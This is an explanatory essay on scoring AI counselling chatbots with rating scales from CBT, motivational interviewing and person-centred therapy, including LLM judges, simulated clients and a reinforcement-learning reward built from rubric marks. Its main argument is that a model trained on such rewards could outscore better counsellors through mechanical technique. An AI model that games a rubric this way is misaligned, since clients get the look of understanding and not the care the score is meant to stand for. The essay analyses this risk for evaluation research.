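# Scoring AI counselling conversations with rubrics from psychological theory, and whether they reward knowledge over warmth

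## Counselling theories, their rating scales, and the objection

An AI counsellor is a chatbot that people talk to about distress or about habits they would like to change. Researchers increasingly build these systems on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024. They found that before ChatGPT, researchers mostly built specialised systems with explicit mechanisms for empathy and for knowledge. Afterwards, more and more of them adapted general-purpose models to emotional support.

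A general-purpose model can talk fluently about nearly anything, so fluent talk about grief or drinking is weak evidence that it counsels well. For better evidence, researchers have borrowed the rating scales that supervisors and trial investigators use on human therapists. They have the model hold a session with a client, usually simulated, and score the transcript with a rubric, a list of qualities with a description of what earns each mark. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), who present *TherapyGym*, a system for testing and training therapy chatbots, justify using these scales by arguing that earlier tests typically scored generic traits such as "empathy" and "helpfulness" without tying them to anything clinicians had validated.

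Critics object that a model can score well on a rubric drawn from psychological theory by applying the theory mechanically, even if the client does not feel understood. Whether this objection is fair depends on what the theories require of a counsellor and what the scales measure.

### Three schools and what they share

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) rests on the idea that how people interpret and respond to events helps keep depression or anxiety going. The therapist helps the client find and test these interpretations. In *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, Young and Beck (1980) describe a fairly structured hour. Therapist and client agree an agenda in about the first five minutes, limit it to one or two problems, check regularly that they understand each other, and discuss homework. When a client voices a bleak belief, the therapist should ask questions that lead the client to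 look at the evidence, rather than argue against the belief. Young and Beck call this guided discovery, and they recommend it because they had observed that patients adopt a new view more readily when they reach it themselves. The manual also covers warmth, sincerity and tact at some length, and it allows for clients who simply need to talk about what is troubling them.

Motivational interviewing came out of work on alcohol and drug problems in the 1980s, and it suits people who are ambivalent about changing. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) call its style guiding and place it between directing (telling people what to do) and following (only listening sympathetically). The counsellor listens for change talk, meaning anything the client says in favour of changing, and encourages more of it. If a man mentions that his children would be happier if he drank less, the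 counsellor takes up that remark instead of adding medical reasons of her own. Miller and Rollnick write that the technical skills are "hollow" without an underlying attitude of partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment.

Person-centred counselling predates motivational interviewing and strongly influenced it. Carl Rogers, who developed it in the United States from the 1940s on, thought that people have a strong drive to become mature and independent, and that counsellors should rely on that drive rather than on their own powers. The counsellor therefore sets no agenda or homework, but provides a warm and permissive atmosphere in which clients can express any feeling, however absurd or contradictory, or keep it to themselves. Limits apply only to behaviour. For example, a child in therapy may not break a window, but the counsellor accepts the child's wish to break it.

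These schools disagree about what helps people, but they might all work for the same reasons. On the common factors view, much of therapy's benefit comes from features that every therapy shares, above all the relationship between therapist and client. *Psychotherapy* (2019) traces the idea to Saul Rosenzweig, who wondered some eighty years earlier whether the factors therapists credit are really the ones that help, and to Jerome Frank, who argued that every form of therapy gives people a setting for finding new meaning in their troubles. Wampold's contextual model is a modern version. As *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (2026) summarises it, therapy works through an empathic relationship, the positive expectations that come with a plausible explanation of one's distress, and the healthy actions that therapy prompts.

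The rival view is that specific procedures make therapy effective, and *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* (2021) points out that CBT's own theory assumes this. *The first session is the one that counts* (2022) concludes that nobody yet knows whether therapies act through common factors, specific ones, or some interaction of the two. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because client and counsellor need to be doing something together for a relationship to form.

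### Fidelity, adherence and competence

Psychotherapy researchers use "fidelity" to mean how well a counsellor delivers a given treatment. It consists of adherence, which is whether the counsellor does what the theory prescribes, and competence, which is how skilfully she does it and how well she fits it to the client. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* (Fairburn and Cooper, 2011) draws a comparison with surgery, where adherence would be choosing the right operation and competence would be performing it well. A counsellor can have either without the other, and the paper describes high adherence with low competence as "doing the right things badly".

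In an invented case, a woman tells her counsellor that her brother died in March, and that she keeps thinking she should have rung him back that week. The counsellor answers, "That is a 'should' statement, which is a common thinking error. What is the evidence for it, and what is the evidence against it? For homework, please write down three of your 'should' statements every day." The counsellor is using CBT techniques when he picks out a specific thought, asks the client to weigh evidence, and sets homework. But he has said nothing about the death, his question sounds like an exam, and he could have given the same homework to anyone. A more skilful counsellor might first say how heavily the unreturned call seems to weigh on the client, and only then ask about evidence, by asking what she knew about her brother's health at the time.

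Many scales combine both parts in a single number. *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001), a British revision of the main CBT scale, gives 0 to a therapist who did not adhere to an aspect of the therapy and 6 to one who adhered to it with very high skill. *CTRS R and CBT Checklist* (A. Miller, 2022, not the William Miller of motivational interviewing) relies more on counting what the therapist did. On its feedback item, a therapist earns 2 points for doing all three things on a list, such as asking for the client's reaction to the session, and a third point only for asking for feedback fluidly throughout the session.

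Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction between adherence and competence in everyday practice, since patients need a therapist who does the right things well. Critics of AI rubrics need it because their complaint is about a counsellor with high adherence and little competence.

### Who rates a session, and with what

Three parties can rate a session: the client, the counsellor, and an outside observer who watches it live, plays a recording or reads a transcript. Only the client knows whether she felt understood. The counsellor knows what he was trying to do, but has a stake in having succeeded. The observer can judge only behaviour, but can apply the same standard to many counsellors. Researchers often combine these views. In a 2025 study of CBT, *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, observers scored the therapists' competence every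 fourth session, while therapists and patients each filled in a questionnaire about their alliance at every session.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is the most widely used observer's scale for CBT, and the one that Huang and colleagues adapted for chatbots. It has eleven items, each a quality such as understanding or homework that the observer scores from 0 to 6. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) gives every even score an anchor, a written description of what earns it. A therapist gets a 2 for understanding, for example, if they can usually rephrase what the patient says outright but repeatedly miss subtler communication. Young and Beck meant the scale to identify a therapist's particular strengths and weaknesses, but clinical trials usually add up the scores and treat 40 out of 66 as the pass mark. The scale fits only CBT, so a person-centred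 counsellor who did her own job perfectly would still get 0 for agenda, strategy, technique and homework, losing 24 of the 66 points.

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) does the same job for motivational interviewing. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) intend it for use in clinical trials, in feedback to practitioners, and as one part of hiring decisions. An observer listens to a random twenty-minute stretch of a session, gives four overall marks from 1 to 5, and counts behaviours such as questions and reflections (statements that give back what the client has said or meant). The technical score averages the marks for encouraging change talk and for not dwelling on reasons against change, and the relational score averages the marks for partnership and empathy. Practitioners could pad the behaviour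 counts, so "Way to go!" earns no credit, and coders typically stop counting repeated affirmations after the first two or three.

The Working Alliance Inventory measures the relationship between client and counsellor. It has separate scales for their agreement on goals, their agreement on tasks, and the bond between them, which together make up the working alliance. Client and counsellor each fill in their own version, which has 36 items in the original and 12 in the short form. Researchers later made an observer's version by changing the pronouns.

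### Simulated clients, LLM judges and rater agreement

Huang and colleagues mention that testing a chatbot on patients in distress raises problems of risk and consent, and repeatedly exposes people to poor models. They therefore use a simulated client, a language model instructed to play a person seeking help. It works from a CBT profile that gives a core belief (say, "I am unlovable"), the automatic thoughts that come with it, and the behaviour that follows. The researchers aim to generate conversations that are plausible as CBT cases, not to reproduce every human nuance. But because the client is not a person, there is no client rating in the ordinary sense, which leaves the observer's rating.

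The observer is often a machine as well. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score a transcript against a rubric. *TherapyGym* gives its judge the whole dialogue, the rubric and some sample utterances for each skill, and the judge returns eleven marks and four yes-or-no flags for unsafe behaviour. Clinicians are too slow and expensive to score thousands of sessions, but an LLM judge can do so, and developers can then use its scores to train the counsellor.

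Rater agreement is the extent to which different raters, whether clinicians or models, give the same marks. Some statistics for it correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between the raters and D_e is the disagreement expected if they had assigned their marks at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rank correlation measures whether the raters put the sessions in the same order, so it can be high even when the marks themselves differ. Huang and colleagues had two licensed CBT practitioners score the same dialogues. On guided discovery, their rank correlation was 0.54 but their alpha was only 0.23, which can happen when one rater is stricter than the other. On homework, both figures were about 0.7.

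Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the raters have to make. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* (2015), trained CTRS raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.61 on fifteen sessions, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they agreed on whether the therapist had passed in 93 per cent of those sessions. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. The most serious problem Young and Beck saw in raters was a halo effect, where someone who thinks a therapist is good gives high marks on everything. Two raters who share that impression will agree with each other even if their marks are wrong.

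### The objection

The worry about what such scores are worth is older than chatbots. Fairburn and Cooper pointed out in 2011 that nobody had established that therapy rating scales measure what their authors say they measure, or that the pass marks pick out sessions good enough to help. Against AI counsellors the objection is more specific, and it is easiest to examine as an argument with four premises:

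1. The total score on a rubric of this kind depends mostly on technique.
2. Judges recognise technique and stock phrases more readily than real understanding.
3. Such scores part from what clients feel.
4. What clients feel matters to whether they improve.

Therefore a mechanical counsellor can outscore a better one.

Invented marks show how this could happen on the CTRS. A mechanical counsellor gets 2 for understanding, 2 for interpersonal effectiveness (the item on warmth and sincerity), and 5 on each of the other nine items, for a total of 49. A more perceptive counsellor gets 6 on both of those items and 3 on each of the others, for a total of 39, one short of the pass mark. The judge has recognised the difference between them, but adding up the marks hides it. A judge who mistook "that sounds really hard" for understanding would widen the gap by raising the mechanical counsellor's two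 low marks.

Neither fault would matter much if the total scores still tracked how clients feel. They might, for instance because counsellors who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, so the objection depends on its claim that scores and feelings diverge. It also depends on "better" in its conclusion meaning better for the client. If feeling understood made no difference to recovery, the counsellor who scored 49 might well be the right choice, and the objection would only be about manners.

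## What empathy and warmth mean, and who can observe them

The objection depends on whether a client feels understood, and this kind of understanding is usually called empathy. Psychotherapy researchers have never agreed on what the word means, which Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, call the first problem in studying it. Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)*, list six components that recur across definitions in healthcare, including asking questions, taking the patient's perspective, engaging emotionally with the patient and acting to help. A counsellor can do well on some of these and badly on others, so an empathy score means little unless we know which ones the rater was looking for.

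### Kinds of empathy, and their neighbours

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels, and how things look to them. Affective empathy is feeling some of it oneself, as when a counsellor's own chest tightens while a client describes a panic attack. Elliott and colleagues link the two to different brain processes and add a third, by which people calm their own distress so that they can help. By some counts, at least 70 per cent of Carl Rogers's replies dealt with what things meant to the client rather than with emotion, although he has a reputation for working with feelings.

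Both of these happen inside the counsellor. Expressed empathy, by contrast, is the understanding that shows in the counsellor's words, which an observer can rate. Felt empathy is the client's own sense of being understood, not what the counsellor feels.

Warmth is friendliness, care and acceptance in the counsellor's manner. It doesn't require understanding: a kind stranger can be warm to someone whose troubles she has misread. Sympathy is sorrow or concern for a person in distress. Bloom, McNeil and colleagues take that definition from Eisenberg, and pass on a warning that counsellors who offer sympathy as if it were empathy can interfere with the counselling. Barrett-Lennard (1993) suggests one reason in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*. Strong sympathy may come from being reminded of one's own suffering, which makes it harder to follow what is particular about the other person's.

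Rogers (1975), in *Empathic*, argued that nobody can accurately sense another person's world without valuing that person, so accurate understanding always conveys care. A good swindler seems to be a counterexample, since he knows what his victim hopes for and fears. Rogers could answer that the swindler isn't empathic, because by empathy he meant entering someone's world without judging it and with one's own aims laid aside. But then understanding and care are linked only by definition, and someone rating a transcript still has to look for each separately.

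### Rogers's conditions, and his complaint about technique

In 1957 Rogers proposed six conditions that he considered necessary and sufficient for therapy to change a person. The client and therapist must be in psychological contact. The client must be incongruent, meaning his picture of himself does not fit his experience, which leaves him vulnerable or anxious. The therapist must be congruent, or genuine, in the relationship. She must have unconditional positive regard for the client, which is acceptance that does not depend on what he says or does. She must understand his view of the world empathically and try to convey that understanding to him. Finally, the client must perceive her regard and her empathy, at least to a minimal degree.

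In this theory, a therapist's understanding has no effect until the client notices it. None of the six conditions is a technique, but people thought Rogers was teaching one. He described how this happened in his 1975 paper.

Early in his career, Rogers listened when he didn't know what else to do. A social worker then taught him to listen for the feelings behind a client's words and to "reflect" them back. Later, at a university, he and his students began recording interviews and played them over and over to find the remarks that had opened a conversation up or made it superficial. Rogers thought they learned a great deal from this, but it drew their attention to what the therapist said and away from how well the therapist was listening. Within a few years people were describing his whole approach as a technique for reflecting feelings or, worse, as repeating the last words the client had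 said. This shocked him so much that he said almost nothing about empathic listening for several years, and the word "reflect" came to make him cringe.

The worry about mechanical counselling is therefore at least half a century old, and it began with human counsellors. Rogers's story also suggests why it keeps coming back. His recordings contained the therapist's replies but not the listening behind them, so people could study, teach and copy only the replies. Transcripts of AI counselling have the same limitation, and developers who train a model on transcripts can train it only on the replies.

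### From the counsellor's understanding to the client's

In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981), a psychologist who built on Rogers's work, described empathy as a cycle with three phases, which he called resonation, expression and reception. The cycle can start once a client is expressing something personal and the counsellor is attending closely. In resonation, the client's experience comes alive in the counsellor's mind. In expression, the counsellor shows this understanding in some way. In reception, the client becomes aware of being understood. What the client says next usually gives some sign of whether that happened, and the cycle begins again.

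The process can fail between any two phases. A counsellor may understand but not want to interrupt an anxious client who keeps talking, or may not find the right words before the session ends. The client may misunderstand a well-judged remark. Barrett-Lennard therefore expected measures from different phases to be moderately associated at most. He thought a very close match would be a reason to doubt the results.

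Only the counsellor can report resonation and only the client can report reception, while the observer sees expression and can pick up hints about reception from how the client responds. Rogers gives the example of a man in a group who had been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator asked whether he was angry with his father, and the man didn't think so. He agreed doubtfully when the facilitator suggested "dissatisfied". When the facilitator suggested "disappointed", the man said at once that this was it, and that he had felt that way since he was a boy. A rater who scored each suggestion separately would count two misses and a hit, although the exchange as a whole went well. The man's reaction is good evidence that he felt understood, but not proof, because people sometimes agree out of politeness. The same reaction from a simulated client is weaker evidence, because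 a language model generated it as a plausible thing for such a client to say.

Observers who read a transcript see less than those who watch a video. In *E-THER* (Tahir, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a psychologist held filmed sessions with eighteen people, and annotators marked where a client's face did not match their words. They found a mismatch in 161 of 789 exchanges, or about one in five. In one, a client described distress with a mostly neutral expression. A text-only chatbot also misses these signs, and a rater who reads only the transcript cannot tell that it missed them.

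Researchers have also tried to test a counsellor's understanding directly, by asking the counsellor to predict how a client will fill in a questionnaire about himself and comparing the prediction with the client's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* objects that someone who assumes that Harvard graduates are self-confident may predict a particular graduate's answers quite well without having engaged with him at all. A language model might likewise do well on such a test from general knowledge, because it has been trained on a vast amount of writing about how anxious or bereaved people tend to feel.

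The evidence on whether the raters agree is mixed. In 1975 Rogers reported, from a single large study of therapy with schizophrenic patients, that clients and impartial judges agreed rather well about a therapist's empathy, while therapists agreed with neither. He suggested that therapists who wanted to improve should let their clients tell them whether they had understood. In later summaries, Elliott and colleagues describe the correlation between observers' and clients' ratings as only moderate, and Barrett-Lennard describes it as usually weak and sometimes absent. Kurtz's thesis compared six measures of empathy and found no statistically reliable correlation between most of them, and several correlations were negative. An observer's score for expressed empathy may partly reflect felt empathy, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for asking the client.

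### Three ways of turning empathy into items

Charles Truax, who worked with Rogers, developed the nine-stage accurate empathy scale in the 1960s for raters who listen to short excerpts of recorded sessions. A therapist at the lowest stage seems unaware of even the client's most obvious feelings, and may be bored or busy giving advice. A therapist at the eighth stage correctly interprets every feeling the client acknowledges and also voices some that the client has barely noticed. This therapist still makes mistakes, but they aren't jarring because the interpretations are tentative and quickly corrected.

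Truax also tested his scale by having four raters score a set of excerpts as recorded, and then score them again with the client's words erased. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.68, about as high as the scale's reliability allowed, so it made little difference whether the raters could hear the client. Rogers welcomed a similar finding from 1953 because it suggested that empathy comes from the therapist and that appealing clients don't simply draw it out. But in 1970 the psychologists Jack Chinsky and Julian Rappaport argued that raters who don't know what the client said cannot be judging accuracy, so they must be responding to something more general about the therapist.

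The critics have the stronger argument. Without the client's words, raters cannot tell a correct interpretation from a confident mistake, even if the reply gives clues to what the client said and they can guess the rest. The scale's wording may have added to the problem, since its description of the eighth stage covers a tentative manner and a serious tone of voice as well as accuracy. Developers could easily repeat Truax's check on an LLM judge by deleting the client's turns and seeing whether the empathy scores change.

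Elliott and colleagues criticise the scales that Truax and his colleague Robert Carkhuff promoted for a different reason. Some of these scales had raters judge whether a reply took something away from what the client had said, was interchangeable with it, or added to it. This works well for reflections but less well for other ways of showing understanding. Barrett-Lennard similarly complained that the training programmes that grew up around the scales concentrated on expression and almost entirely left out what the counsellor understands and what the client receives.

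The people in the relationship answer the questions in his own Relationship Inventory. A client rates how true statements such as "He appreciates what my experience feels like to me" are of the counsellor. Some statements describe a lack of empathy, such as "He understands my words but not the way I feel," which sums up the objection to mechanical counselling. The inventory also covers regard, how unconditional that regard is, and congruence.

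But clients show halo effects too. In a review of more than twenty studies, most of which used this inventory, empathy correlated at 0.62 with congruence and 0.53 with positive regard. A client may therefore give a counsellor high marks for understanding partly because the client likes and trusts him. Elliott and colleagues note, though, that empathy emerges as a separate factor when researchers analyse individual items instead of the totals for each part, so clients seem to distinguish somewhat between being understood and being liked.

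The Therapist Empathy Scale is a more recent scale for observers. Decker, Nich and colleagues (2013), in *Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale*, tested its nine items on 315 sessions of motivational interviewing by 91 therapists. The items cover thinking, feeling, attitude and attunement to the client. Rater agreement was high, with intraclass correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so trained observers can evidently agree about expressed empathy. It is less clear that they can tell its parts apart, because Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale go together, was 0.94. That implies an average correlation of roughly 0.64 between any two of the nine items. Empathy may be that unified, or the raters may have formed one overall impression and scored every item to match.

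Therapists with high empathy scores also tended to score well on adherence to motivational interviewing (correlations of 0.50 to 0.67) and competence in it (0.56 to 0.69). Decker and colleagues count this as support for the scale, which is reasonable because therapists are meant to show empathy in motivational interviewing. The correlations are also some evidence against the critics, since they suggest that technique and expressed empathy usually go together among human counsellors. But the correlations would be much the same if raters gave high marks on everything to therapists they liked.

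According to *Formality in psychotherapy*, one item on the scale covers how expressive the therapist's voice is, including whether its pitch varies to suit the client's mood. A rater scoring a text-only chatbot must drop or reinterpret that item. Benchmarks for AI counsellors such as *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still draw on established psychological scales to score text.

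Researchers can measure felt empathy quickly when they have real clients to ask. Bennett-Weston and colleagues asked 521 patients a single question about how empathic their practitioner had been. The answers correlated at 0.84 with a well-known ten-item patient questionnaire, or at 0.76 when patients answered by choosing between pictures of faces.

### Four replies to one client

In an invented case, a man who has looked after his father for six years tells a counsellor, "Dad moved into a care home on Monday. Everyone keeps telling me I must be relieved." He does feel relieved, and he is ashamed of it.

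A counsellor might answer, "You are relieved, and you feel guilty about it. Carers commonly report this." The interpretation is accurate, and it is perceptive because the man has mentioned neither guilt nor any relief of his own. Its content alone would put it near the top of Truax's scale. But the counsellor states it as fact and gives the man no opening to correct it. Barrett-Lennard quotes the psychologist Laura Rice, who wanted reflections "to unfold rather than package experience", and this reply packages it. The man might agree with the inventory's statement about a counsellor who understands from "a detached, objective point of view", or he might be grateful that somebody finally said it.

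A warmer counsellor says, "Oh, I'm so sorry. You must miss him terribly, and he's lucky to have a son who loves him so much." She is kind, but she has misunderstood him. Her praise may make things worse by giving him one more person to disappoint. A rater who saw only her half of the conversation couldn't tell that she had misunderstood. Even a rater who had read the man's words might not notice, because most people would expect a son to miss his father.

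A counsellor who has learned reflection as a trick might say, "So your dad moved into a care home on Monday, and everyone keeps telling you that you must be relieved." This is the caricature that upset Rogers. The reply contains no error, and it would score above the warm misunderstanding on a scale that grades replies by whether they subtract from, match or add to what the client said. Said once, in a gentle voice, it might encourage the man to keep talking, but he would probably notice if the counsellor kept doing it.

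Finally, a counsellor might ask, "Is that hard to hear because it's partly true?" The question doesn't name an emotion or offer sympathy, but the counsellor could hardly have thought of it without understanding the man's situation. Barrett-Lennard makes this point about simple questions in general and counts them among the ways of expressing empathy. The man can also easily say no. Under the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, a coder would count this reply as a question and the parroted one as a reflection, although the coder's overall mark for empathy could correct for that. This is arguably the best of the four replies, but it has the fewest outward signs of empathy, and a judge who looked for empathic phrases would find none. One invented example can't show how often judges underrate such replies, only that they could easily do so.

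### What the machine feels and what the client feels

People who doubt that AI can counsel often fail to distinguish the claim that a machine feels nothing from the claim that its client does not feel understood. Barrett-Lennard's definitions help to separate them. He does not count a counsellor's merely mirroring the client's words in a concerned manner as expressed empathy, because it doesn't come from any resonation. He saw reflections as a channel for empathy, and empathy itself as the active ingredient. If a language model has no inner experience, nothing it writes can be expressed empathy in his strict sense.

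No observer could apply that test to a transcript, however, because a counsellor who resonates with the client and one who doesn't can say the same sentence. A rubric can only score the understanding that shows in the words. Whether the client feels understood is a separate question, and it doesn't depend only on what the counsellor feels. The client gets no direct benefit from a human counsellor who is deeply moved but says nothing. If a chatbot that feels nothing asks the man whether the remark is hard to hear because it's partly true, he may feel understood for the first time that week. He might feel this less if he kept in mind that he was talking to a machine, but researchers would need to ask clients to find out.

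It may still be wrong for a machine to write as though it cared, which some critics call "deceptive empathy". That objection is about honesty and can matter a great deal, but to show that a rubric fails to measure the client's experience, critics need evidence about what clients feel. One example is a questionnaire Tahir and colleagues mention, on which users rate how empathic a technology seems to them. They also cite research in which third parties judged AI to be more compassionate than human experts in some contexts. Those ratings are evidence about expressed empathy, because the raters were judging replies to somebody else. The people who had asked for help might have rated the replies differently.

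## How a counselling scale is turned into an automatic test

A supervisor who scores a human therapist needs a recording, a scale and about an hour. Developers who want to score thousands of AI sessions must also decide which parts of the scale can be scored from a transcript, who plays the client, how long the conversation lasts, what to tell the judge, and how to combine the judge's marks into one number. Each decision affects what that number means. This section uses *TherapyGym*, the system that Huang and colleagues built on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), as its main example because they describe nearly every step.

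### Why builders start from a clinical scale

Huang and colleagues object to generic ratings of "empathy" and "helpfulness" because they are not based on a clinical standard. They also criticise exam-style tests, in which a model answers questions about psychology or names a disorder, because these measure knowledge of therapy but not the ability to conduct it. Other tests ask a judge which of two conversations is better, but the resulting ranking gives developers little idea of what to improve. The CTRS comes with written standards that supervisors already use to train people, and a developer can see from a low mark for homework what the model failed to do.

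One of their transcripts shows what a generic rating can miss. A simulated client says that people never listen, that something awful always happens, and finally that they feel like a burden. An untrained model answers that the client deserves to feel heard, calls the dark thoughts "a protection built from pain", and says the client is not a burden. The replies are kind, and a rater could reasonably give them a 4 out of 5 for empathy. But in the conversation as printed, the model asks no questions. It never finds out what the client expects to happen, or whether feeling like a burden has led to thoughts of suicide. A CBT supervisor, or anyone scoring the conversation for guided discovery, would notice this immediately.

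This is a good argument against vague items and for using an established scale, but it doesn't show that technique is a better thing to measure than empathy. A developer who wanted a clinically grounded measure of empathy could use Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory, published in 1962, eighteen years before the CTRS manual.

### From scale to rubric

Using the CTRS commits a test to CBT, and its designers must then decide which of the scale's eleven items to keep. In *CACTUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated more than 31,000 synthetic CBT conversations for training counsellor models and built a test called CounselingEval to compare the results. The test uses three of the scale's general items (understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration) and three of its CBT items (guided discovery, focus on key thoughts or behaviours, and strategy for change).

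Lee and colleagues' reasons for dropping the other five items vary in strength. They saw no need to score the agenda because the counsellor receives an intake form that already describes the client's problem. They dropped feedback, pacing and homework because they thought these depended on non-verbal behaviour or practical tasks that text-based counselling lacks. This is fair for pacing, since a transcript doesn't show how long anything took. But a counsellor can type "Does that make sense to you?" or ask a client to keep a diary, so feedback and homework can appear in text. They left out the application of CBT techniques because they believed GPT models couldn't apply them. If so, that was a reason to keep the item, because leaving out what models do badly makes them look better than they are.

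Huang and colleagues kept all eleven items and most of the Beck Institute's wording, including criteria that can't be judged from a transcript. To earn a 6 for feedback, the therapist must respond well to the patient's non-verbal feedback, and the example given for a 6 in understanding is a sympathetic tone of voice.

The anchors also differ in how much interpretation they need. On the agenda item, a therapist gets 0 for setting no agenda, 2 for a vague or incomplete one, and 4 for agreeing with the patient on specific problems, such as anxiety at work. To get a 6, the therapist must set an agenda that has clear priorities and suits the time available, and then follow it. A judge can check most of this by looking for particular sentences.

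For understanding, a therapist who repeatedly misses even what the patient says outright gets 0, and one who understands only what is said outright gets 2. A therapist who generally grasps the patient's "internal reality", including what the patient only hints at, gets 4, and one who grasps it thoroughly and is adept at showing it gets 6. To tell a 2 from a 4, the judge has to detect the hints too, so if it misses the same hint as the counsellor, it will also miss the counsellor's mistake.

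For interpersonal effectiveness, a therapist scores 0 for hostile or demeaning behaviour, 2 for sometimes seeming impatient, aloof or insincere, and 4 for satisfactory warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism. A 6 requires levels of these qualities that are optimal "for this particular patient in this session". A therapist could therefore lose marks for being too effusive with a reserved client, but only if the judge can tell that the client is reserved.

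The CTRS has no item for dangerous behaviour, so Huang and colleagues added the four safety flags. The judge raises a flag if the counsellor recommends specific medication, or fails to address a crisis, abuse, or functional impairment (serious trouble coping with work or daily life). The researchers drew the flags from a professional code of ethics for counsellors and earlier research on harmful replies by language models, with advice from a CBT specialist.

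### Clients, conversations and the judge

The test also needs clients, which Huang and colleagues took from Patient-ψ, a simulator that other researchers had designed for training therapists. In one profile, a man is stuck on a website he is building and thinks it may not be worth continuing. He feels anxious and avoids the work by daydreaming or looking for approval on social media. He believes he is worthless and unwanted, and that he has no value unless people acknowledge what he makes. The language model playing him receives all of this, with instructions to let it shape his tone without referring to it directly, to reveal deeper concerns gradually, and to keep each reply to three sentences. The original set had 106 profiles. Because training requires many more, the researchers used another program to expand it to 13,093.

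The counsellor model gets much less instruction. Its prompt casts it as a professional CBT therapist helping people online and asks for colloquial, concise replies. The prompt doesn't mention agendas, homework or the CTRS. A low mark for agenda could therefore mean that the model can't set one, or that it didn't because the prompt didn't ask for one. The second problem is much easier to fix, since rewriting the prompt alone more than doubled one model's average score.

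Each conversation has ten turns, five for each side, which Huang and colleagues compare to ten or fifteen minutes of online therapy. They chose this length to give the counsellor enough room to show the main CBT skills while keeping the costs of generating and rating conversations manageable. But Young and Beck wrote their manual for an hour-long session. A counsellor who uses one of five replies on the agenda, one on homework and one on asking for feedback has two left for everything else. Good listening often means letting a client talk for a while, which in this format uses up the counsellor's few replies.

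The judge is told to act as an expert clinical psychologist, to choose an odd number when the therapist falls between two anchors, and to support each mark with evidence from the conversation. Huang and colleagues tried three models as judges and got the best results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding short examples of each skill slightly improved its agreement with clinicians. Adding whole conversations with their human marks made the judges worse, possibly because the prompt became too long.

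### One conversation, scored

An invented example shows how the marks are assigned. A trainee teacher tells a CBT chatbot that her class got out of hand last week while her mentor was watching, and that she isn't cut out for teaching. The chatbot suggests spending the session on that thought and asks whether she wants to cover anything else. She doesn't, but she adds that her mother taught for thirty years and has stopped asking how it's going.

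The chatbot asks what evidence there is for and against the thought that she isn't cut out for teaching. She mentions the noise as evidence for it, and a younger class that did well in a test as evidence against. She has also called in sick three times since the lesson. "So one class went badly and another did well," the chatbot replies. "What does that tell you about the thought?" She supposes it was only one bad lesson, though it doesn't feel like that. The chatbot calls this a more balanced thought and asks her to write down one thing that went well after each lesson this week. "If I go in," she says. "Great," it answers. "Did today's session make sense to you?"

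A judge might mark the conversation as follows.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 4 | They agree on a specific problem, but the chatbot doesn't plan the time |
| Feedback | 2 | It asks once, at the very end, and ignores "it doesn't feel like that" |
| Understanding | 2 | It summarises her words correctly but misses the remark about her mother |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 3 | It is polite, but "Great" is a careless reply to "If I go in" |
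| Collaboration | 4 | It asks for her views and gives her an active part |
| Pacing | 4 | It wastes no time |
| Guided discovery | 4 | She reaches the new conclusion herself |
| Focus on key thoughts | 4 | It picks out one important thought and stays with it |
| Strategy for change | 3 | The plan is coherent but takes no account of her absences |
| CBT techniques | 4 | It weighs the evidence in a standard way |
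| Homework | 3 | The task is clear and relevant, but she can do it only if she goes to work |

The total is 37 out of 66, three short of the usual pass mark. Two supervisors would probably agree on the mark for the agenda. Understanding is harder to score, because a judge who took the accurate summary as a sign of good listening could give it a 4. The mark for interpersonal effectiveness is uncertain because a human counsellor might have said "Great" with a wry smile that made it kind.

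The judge should also raise the flag for functional impairment, because the trainee is missing work and the chatbot never mentions it.

### From eleven marks to one reward

A developer can use these marks to compare models, but Huang and colleagues also wanted to train on them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model holds several conversations with the same simulated client and the training makes it more likely to produce conversations like the higher-scoring ones. For this the computer needs a single number for each conversation, called the reward:

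R = Σ wᵢ × (CTRSᵢ ÷ 6) − Σ λⱼ × Fⱼ

CTRSᵢ is the mark on item i, and dividing it by 6 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ sets how much that item counts. Fⱼ is 1 if the judge raised safety flag j and 0 otherwise, and λⱼ is the penalty for that flag. Huang and colleagues set every weight to 1 and every penalty to 0.1.

The researchers left guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques out of the sum because their two clinicians had agreed too little about them. This is a reasonable precaution, since a reward that depends on marks the experts can't agree on would teach the model something arbitrary. But it removes guided discovery, the item that most directly distinguishes helping a client to think from telling her what to think.

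The trainee's conversation scores 29 marks on the nine remaining items. Dividing this by 6 gives 4.83, and subtracting 0.1 for the flag leaves a reward of 4.73 out of a possible 9. One extra mark on any item would add 0.17, so the chatbot would gain more from planning the session's time slightly better than from addressing the trainee's absence from work, unless the judge also gave it credit for addressing the absence under the understanding or strategy items. The penalty is also 0.1 if a counsellor ignores a client in immediate danger.

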